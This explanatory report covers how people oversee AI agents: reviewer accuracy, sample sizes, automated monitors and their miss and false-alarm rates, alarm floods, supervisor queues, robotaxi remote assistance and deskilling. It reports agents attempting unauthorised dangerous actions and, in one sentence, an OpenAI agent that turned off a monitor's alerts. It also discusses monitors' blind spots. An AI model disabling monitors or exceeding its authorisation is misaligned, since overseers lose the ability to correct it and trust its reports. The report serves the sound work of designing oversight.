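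In the third experiment, an improved interface that set out requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster (effect size 0.65). Accuracy barely changed (0.18), and people who missed an error were more confident in the agent than with the original log (0.85). A company that measured only review time would consider the new interface a success. In both this study and *Looks Fine to Me*, people's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

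### Reviewers who get used to an agent

Outside experiments, reviewers also become more approving as they gain experience with agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from coding agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on individual lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

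In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' proposals less often than those of people in the same projects, but by June they approved them about ten percentage points more often. The change therefore did not come from reviewers becoming more lenient with everyone. The proposals did not get shorter either, and experience explained the change better than the date did.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers who came to approve more also commented less. But reviewers mostly comment on problems, so if agents' code got better, they would write fewer comments even if they read every line just as closely. Yu and colleagues have no measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule out that reviewers' trust was justified. The time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues more than longer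 reading.

They recommend rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their approval rate compares with the number of defects found later. That comparison would also answer the open question of whether reviewers are right to relax, which they are if approvals rise and defects don't.

### What a sample can find

When nobody can review everything, a company can review a random sample. Write p for the share of outputs that are bad, H for the reviewer's hit rate and n for the number of outputs in the sample. Then, if bad outputs occur independently,

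chance that the sample contains at least one bad output = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that the reviewer finds at least one = 1 − (1 − Hp)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who catches 39% of bad outputs, like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, has only about a one-in-three chance of finding any in that sample, so the company has about a two-in-three chance of seeing a clean report.

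| Share of outputs that are bad | Sample of 100 contains one | Reviewer finds one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 86% | About 150 |
| 1% | 63% | 33% | About 760 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4% | About 7,600 |

A perfect reviewer would need about 300 reviews in the middle row. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* averaged just under eight minutes on tasks with a silent defect, including time spent working with the agent. At that pace, 760 reviews would take about 100 hours. If a perfect reviewer finds no failures in a sample of 100, a failure rate above 3% is unlikely. If the reviewer catches 39% of failures, the same result makes only rates above about 7.5% unlikely.

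Hit rates differ widely from the average depending on the type of failure. The chance of finding a bad output in a sample of 100 would be 53% if all the bad outputs were like the billing defect, which 75% of participants fixed, but 8% if they were all like the timetable defect. Having two people review each output independently would raise the hit rate for the timetable defect only from 8% to 16%.

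Sampling also stops very few individual failures. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 contains one bad output on average, and a reviewer who catches 40% of the bad outputs they see will catch an average of 0.4. The other 99.6 go through, unless finding one prompts someone to look for more of the same kind. Sampling is worthwhile when a failure is likely to recur, because finding one instance lets people correct the agent's instructions and search its earlier work, as Sumner did during the Bun rewrite.

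Sampling the outputs most likely to fail can help more than taking a larger sample. If 1% of all outputs fail, and nine tenths of the failures come from one tenth of the outputs, the failure rate in that tenth is 9%. The same reviewer then has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure in a sample of 100 from that tenth. The company should still review a few of the other outputs, because it may be wrong about where the failures are.

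### Choosing what to approve and what to sample

Approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo and that the task may need, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. Anthropic estimates that such actions make up 0.8% of tool calls, so an agent making 1,000 calls would ask for approval about 8 times. If no task needs an action, forbidding it is better than asking for approval. People in Yan's experiment set only 16 of 140 rules to "never", but those rules blocked every unauthorised action they covered.

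Supervisors should also approve plans, since people seem to read them and can judge whether the agent has understood the task. If the plan changes during the run, the agent should go back to the supervisor. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

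Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment provides no evidence that an ordinary approval prompt will make them good at this. It would probably help to schedule the decision, assign it to someone who knows the system and give them enough time to examine the change. The prompt should state plainly what will change and how much, who will receive any data, and whether the change is reversible. Where possible, it should include a diff or a list of the affected records.

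Reviewing a sample works well when outputs are numerous, similar and correctable, as long as reviews are frequent enough to catch errors while they can still be corrected. Drafts, routine code changes and sorted records usually qualify. If a single output could do serious harm, someone has to review every output before it is used or rely on other safeguards, because a sample will miss most failures.

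Reviewers need to see the original requirements next to the result, a list of what the automatic checks did not test, and the agent's assumptions, including any information it looked for but did not find. The full log should be available to investigate suspicions, but it shouldn't be the main thing they read. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents adapt this material to the task and the reviewer, for example with a short account of how a data program handled missing values. This is still a proposal, and if the agent made a mistake, the same agent would be writing the account.

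Reviewers should therefore also have a way to check the work without relying on the agent's description, such as looking at the actual database or running a test with their own figures. In the billing task, testing a charge and an equal refund would have been enough. Better summaries can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, so a company should try a new review screen on work with known errors before relying on it.

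## Relying on alarms and automated monitors

When an agent does too much for people to approve or review, a company can have software check everything and call a person only when something looks wrong, which is called supervision by exception. The supervisor doesn't have to keep watch for long periods, because an automated monitor doesn't tire. But the supervisor depends on the monitor to flag the right events, and must still respond properly when it does.

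If the monitor can only raise an alarm, both steps have to succeed:

chance of catching a failure = monitor's hit rate × chance that the supervisor responds correctly in time

If a monitor flags 83% of failures and a supervisor correctly handles 60% of real alarms, together they will catch about half of the failures. If the monitor also blocks the flagged action until the supervisor reviews it, a slow response delays the work but doesn't allow the harm.

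### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives error rates for the monitor in Claude Code. In a test on 10,000 actions that agents had taken for Anthropic's staff, the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. That is somewhat worse than the 11% it missed in Anthropic's August comparison with human testers, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

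Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the monitor then blocks about 40 harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 dangerous ones, so only one block in 49 is justified. The table shows how the share of justified blocks changes with how common dangerous actions are, if the two error rates stay the same.

| Dangerous actions | False blocks per 10,000 actions | Justified blocks per 10,000 actions | Share of blocks that are justified |
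|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 83 | 2 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 8.3 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 0.83 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 0.083 | 1 in 480 |

Catching more of the dangerous actions would barely change this. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, even a monitor that caught them all would be right in only one block in 41. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise the share to one in 25. For half of the blocks to be justified, the monitor could block only about one in 12,000 harmless actions.

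Anthropic's monitor uses two checks to reduce false alarms. A fast check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. If it were used alone, about one block in 900 would be justified. A slower check then re-examines only the flagged actions, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. Besides making the monitor less likely to block, the slower check seems to improve its ability to tell overreaching actions from harmless ones, since sensitivity (d′) rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. These d′ values are rough estimates because the hit and false alarm rates come from different sets of actions.

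Alarms can be useful even when most of them are false. A person looking for the dangerous action would have to examine 10,000 actions without the monitor but only about 41 with it, which takes less than an hour and a half at two minutes each. But checking them becomes difficult at scale. If 100 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, the monitor wrongly blocks about 400 of them, and checking those blocks takes more than 13 hours a day.

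Claude Code therefore calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Until then, the agent receives the reason for each block and looks for a safer way to continue. If false blocks occur independently, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 of them, but they probably cluster in certain tasks. The drawback is that the user may never hear of a single justified block, which could be the first sign that an agent is misbehaving, so someone should review a sample of the blocks afterwards.

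*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends monitoring the riskiest work most closely, which raises prevalence just as targeted sampling does. It also points out that the person reviewing an alarm may need to know the field. For example, if a monitor flags a bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory.

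### How people respond to false alarms

Other fields have long had mostly false alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites estimates that between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid. It also cites a 2023 report by the security software company Vectra AI, in which cybersecurity teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and called 83% false.

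People who get many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were real, so those whose alarms were real a quarter of the time answered about a quarter of them. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

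Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy when real and false alarms look alike, because a person who answers a quarter of the alarms at random catches only a quarter of the real ones. It is better to answer every alarm if the possible harm justifies the effort, and otherwise to switch the alarm off. With one real alarm in 49 and two minutes per check, finding one real failure takes about 98 minutes, which is worth the time if the failure would have destroyed a production database. But a supervisor who matched responses to that rate would ignore 98% of the alarms. A rate of one in 49 is well outside the range tested in the experiment, so the share that people actually ignore might be different.

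Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital, where 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one. The researchers did not assign the alarms at random, so busy periods may have caused both the extra alarms and the slower responses.

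Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alarms. In 2009, Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 warnings of possible collisions, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded to them later. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they could judge a warning quickly, and they had often redirected the aircraft before the warning came. An alarm about an AI agent should likewise include the command, the affected files and the user's original request, so that the supervisor can check it without having to investigate.

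Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when no alarm sounds. A person who learns that a monitor misses failures relies on it less and starts checking the system directly. This takes time from other work but helps catch what the monitor misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested the effects of misses and false alarms on 32 students who monitored a system while tracking a target. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more.

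But people can adjust to misses only if they find out about them, and failures that set off no alarm often stay hidden. The supervisor of a long-running agent can therefore become slow to answer alarms and still be too confident when there are none.

### Alarm floods

A supervisor who can handle the average number of alarms may still be overwhelmed when one fault sets off many at once. This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to the investigation report by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a morning thunderstorm started a fire and disturbed several units. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

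One of the cracker's valves had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no normal way out, and escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where refineries burn off excess gas. The pipes could not withstand so much liquid, and about five hours after the storm, one broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and caused about £48 million of damage.

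In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive found that there were too many alarms, the company had prioritised them poorly, and the displays didn't help the operators understand what was happening. Even if each alarm had been correct, the operators could not have read them all and worked out that they all related to a single closed valve. They needed an overview of what was flowing in and out.

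In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. It gives these benchmarks for each operator:

| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | One in 2 minutes | Likely too demanding |
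| | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major disturbance | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |

The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, is similar. It treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator position and about 300 as the manageable maximum. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

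These limits come mainly from industrial experience and apply to control rooms, so they are only a rough guide for AI agents. Under them, 4,484 security alerts a day would need 15 positions staffed around the clock, and the 400 false blocks from 100 agents would be too many for one position.

Grouping alarms by cause gives supervisors less to read. If a shared database fails and 60 agents report errors, the supervisor needs one alarm about the database, with the 60 reports attached. Removing alarms that nobody can act on also helps. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine's cybersecurity display where some alerts require repairs in port and others never clear, so the sailor on watch learns to disregard the display. They propose that software hold back low-value alerts when the submarine's data suggest that the crew is busy. They have not yet tested whether those data predict how well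 people review alerts, and they warn that holding alerts back could encourage complacency.

### How many systems one person can serve

Suppose that an agent runs for 18 minutes between calls for help and that each call takes the supervisor two minutes. Each agent then needs two minutes of attention in every 20. If the calls arrive in perfect rotation, one person can serve at most

(18 + 2) ÷ 2 = 10 agents

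Real calls arrive at irregular times, so some have to wait. In the simplest queueing model, calls arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly around an average of S minutes, and one person handles them in order. If the person is busy for a share u of the time, then

average time from call to resolution = S ÷ (1 − u)

| Supervisor's workload | Average time to resolve a two-minute call | Calls that take more than 10 minutes |
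|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 95% | 40 minutes | 78% |

A supervisor who is busy 90% of the time still has six free minutes in every hour, but the average call takes ten times as long to resolve, including the wait, as it does to handle. If the detection window is ten minutes, the supervisor will be too late for most calls, even without making any mistakes. A company that wants prompt answers therefore has to pay supervisors for some idle time.

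The model assumes that new calls keep coming at the same rate no matter how many agents are waiting. If a waiting agent stops work and can't call again, the queue is shorter than the model predicts. With ten such agents, the supervisor is busy about 83% of the time and calls take an average of six minutes to resolve. With twenty, they take 22 minutes, and more than half of the agents are usually stopped.

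False alarms take as much of a person's time as real ones. If alarms keep the person overseeing the system busy 90% of the time and half of them are false, a better monitor that eliminates the false ones cuts that workload to 45% and the average time from alarm to resolution from 20 minutes to 3.6.

Sharing the calls among several people also shortens the wait. When ten supervisors each handle their own agents at a 90% workload, a call takes an average of 20 minutes. If they share one queue, the average drops to about 3.3 minutes, because a call has to wait only when all ten are busy. This works well for brief, self-contained questions but less well for long agent runs, because each handover takes time.

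### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies supervise large fleets by exception, with remote staff who help when a car requests advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously. In China, Pony.ai has increased the number of cars per remote safety operator from 20 to 30, according to Huxiu's 2026 article on the industry's costs, *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？*.

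| | Cars per person | Staff time per car per hour at full workload | At 50% workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, earlier | 20 | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Pony.ai, 2026 | 30 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |

The companies' figures aren't strictly comparable. Waymo counts parked and charging cars in its fleet, so its staff have more time for each car on the road. It also counts a team that deals with collisions and the police among its staff, which reduces that time.

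One person can oversee many cars because the calls are short and a car can usually wait. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that a typical interaction lasts seconds and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Its letter was published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) and letters from five other companies. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, says they should stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

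Whether the staff have enough time also depends on how often the cars call, which none of the seven companies would disclose, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Without the call rate, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's staff, at 43 cars per person, are half idle or nearly overloaded. Working conditions also vary, with May Mobility requiring a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and Aurora using 12-hour shifts with breaks.

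A remote assistant's quick answer can also be wrong. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Markey's office, which is critical of the industry, takes this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The incident at least shows that the car's own check doesn't catch every human mistake.

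Waymo had too few people to answer its cars' requests promptly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

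The queueing model above would not have predicted this, because it treats each car's call as independent of the others. If 700 two-minute calls are spread over an hour, 70 people can handle them at a third of their full workload. If all 700 arrive at once, the same people need 20 minutes to clear them. Stopping to wait for help is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of cars that stop together can block a city. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult when each car is treated as a separate call.

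The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo later paused service. It also began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations, which shortens the queue but removes some human checks. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary.

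A company running AI agents should plan for many of them needing help at once. If all its agents use one login service and the service fails, they may all send requests for help within a minute. The company needs a way to pause them together, and should check beforehand that pausing them won't do harm.

### What automated monitors overlook

Robotaxis and AI agents that ask for help do so only when their software recognises a problem. A separate monitor can catch some of the problems that the software misses, but it will also fail to detect some.

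A monitor told to look for particular dangers may not report others. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four AI models 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report every significant finding, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. In another test with 24 cases, a second, open-ended check recovered every finding the first had omitted.

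Shin generated the cases from templates and used AI models to score the answers, with some checks by hand. Results also varied widely among the seven models in the wider study, and one leading model usually reported the danger regardless. The experiment doesn't establish a miss rate for monitors of AI agents, but it does support adding a general check to a monitor that looks for listed dangers. The general check will add false alarms. If it wrongly flags another 0.4% of harmless actions, the supervisor of 10,000 actions will have about 80 false alarms instead of 40.

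A monitor can also share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if developers built both from similar models. The monitor that Anthropic described in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family as the agent. Anthropic makes the two somewhat more independent by withholding the agent's explanations from the monitor, so they can't sway its judgment of the agent's actions. But similar training could still lead both to misjudge the same situation.

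The same problem limits what a second monitor can add. Two monitors that each miss 17% of dangerous actions will both miss only about 3% if their errors are independent, but still 17% if their errors are identical. A company can't tell from their separate miss rates where between 3% and 17% the real figure lies, so it has to test them on the same failures. A monitor that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgment, such as a count of database records before and after a task, is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake. An independent safeguard offers more protection because it doesn't need anyone to answer an alarm.

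The absence of alarms can mean that the monitor has stopped working. On 3 October 2026 an OpenAI agent turned off a monitor's alerts, and a supervisor who relied on alarms alone would have seen no sign of this. A company can detect such failures by sending a harmless test event through the monitor every hour. If no alarm follows, someone should pause the agents until the monitor works again.

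## Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who answers an alarm at once still has to work out what happened and then choose the right response. After the alert of 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff took weeks to work out what had happened. Taking over is hardest for people who have been watching a system instead of doing the work themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on automated plants and aircraft. She begins with designers, who consider the operator unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also check that the automation works and take over when it doesn't.

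Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring only, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong.

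Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

The person taking over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over an automated plant in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

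A failure usually calls for unusual actions, so the person who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to leave that person less skilled and busier. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to take over, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She drew on experiments for parts of this argument but did not test it as a whole.

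### Losing track of the work

A supervisor who has lost track of what a system is doing is out of the loop, and is slow or unable to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People chose routes for car journeys with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. The help ranged from none, through advice, to the program making the decisions itself. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

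People with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what it meant, took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had worked under full automation had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. People who kept some control lost less awareness. A supervisor who reads every line of an agent's log may therefore understand the work less well than someone who made the decisions.

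*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how performance changes with the degree of automation. The degree rises as software moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or as it does more of the work at any of these stages. At higher degrees, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once the software moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Most AI agents choose and carry out their actions, so they are well past that point.

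Other results fit this pattern less neatly. Endsley and her colleague Kaber ran an experiment with 30 people, published as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the execution of a task helped most in normal operation and hurt recovery from failures, but people had better situation awareness when software chose between the options. Bainbridge also cites a study in which pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think.

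Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory averages can't predict performance in a real control room. They later reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that nuclear operators in a realistic simulator did not show the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of their prediction. Wickens had already argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that refining the model could answer some criticism of its usefulness to designers.

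The laboratory evidence gives good reason to expect that people who only watch a system will take over less well when it fails. It doesn't show how much worse a trained team with good displays would do, so a company can't predict its own takeover time from the meta-analysis alone.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, its cameras and the operator's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence of events.

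| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
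| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

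The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed the woman's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking and to give the operator time to take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

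The car came out of a curve 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. This estimate seems cautious, because at the braking force police measured for that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds without braking. But even by this calculation, the operator looked up too late to stop the car, and the alert came even later.

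The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching a show is a much more serious lapse than the reduced checking in most experiments, and it broke a company rule. But Uber had caught 18 operators violating its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to expect the problem.

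The company had removed another protection about five months before the crash by going from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

Uber's software also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, because their radar could interfere with Uber's and the two systems could send conflicting brake commands. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Without any response from the driver, the brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked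 perfectly, but the result illustrates the value of a protection that works even when the operator isn't watching the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person driving looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

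### How much skill people lose

The operator in Tempe had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Someone who is paying attention can still fail for lack of practice, and a few studies have measured this.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, though they seldom practised either. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade. For people who supervise AI agents, the thinking skills matter more, since taking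 over usually means diagnosing a problem.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction, by the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

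| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The first two rows differ by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If lost skill caused the whole drop, then in about one patient in 17, doctors found no adenomas when they would earlier have found at least one.

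The study was observational, so changes other than exposure to AI could explain the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other factors. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that something besides skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

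People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The study tested a single short session with an assistant that answered questions, not months of supervising an agent, but its results make it risky to assume that new staff will learn to diagnose failures by watching AI do the work.

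### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors who leave the work to an agent get less practice looking for evidence and questioning conclusions. To keep up with its output, they also come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time, they become less able to find errors even when they try.

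The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads well, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

The position paper, published in August 2026, contains no measurements of its own. Much of its evidence on declining abilities comes from research on other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Its evidence on agents consists largely of accounts from developers and observations of their work, including reports that they feel distant from the code they have to review.

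The earlier measurements with agents, such as those by Anthropic and by Yu and colleagues, mostly concern behaviour, so people may have checked less without becoming any worse at finding problems when they looked. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* even got better at fixing silent defects as they went on.

The claim that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to find failures without AI help remains a reasonable hypothesis, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that tests it directly. Such a study would measure how well people find failures unaided, then test them again on similar failures after they had supervised agents for some months. It would also need a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand.

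They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions across many steps and its abilities keep changing. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show whether people get worse at overseeing them over time.

### Practice and drills

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. A software team could have each developer diagnose and fix a bug without AI every week.

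Nobody knows how much manual practice is enough to maintain skill. In the Polish centres, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, so if they did lose skill, frequent manual work didn't prevent it. The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes an experiment that varied the share of time 30 people worked with automation, from none to all of it. The share of time had little effect on their situation awareness or performance compared with the kind of automation they used. The experiment used simulator trials and didn't measure skills over months or years, but its results don't support the idea that occasional manual control keeps people in the loop.

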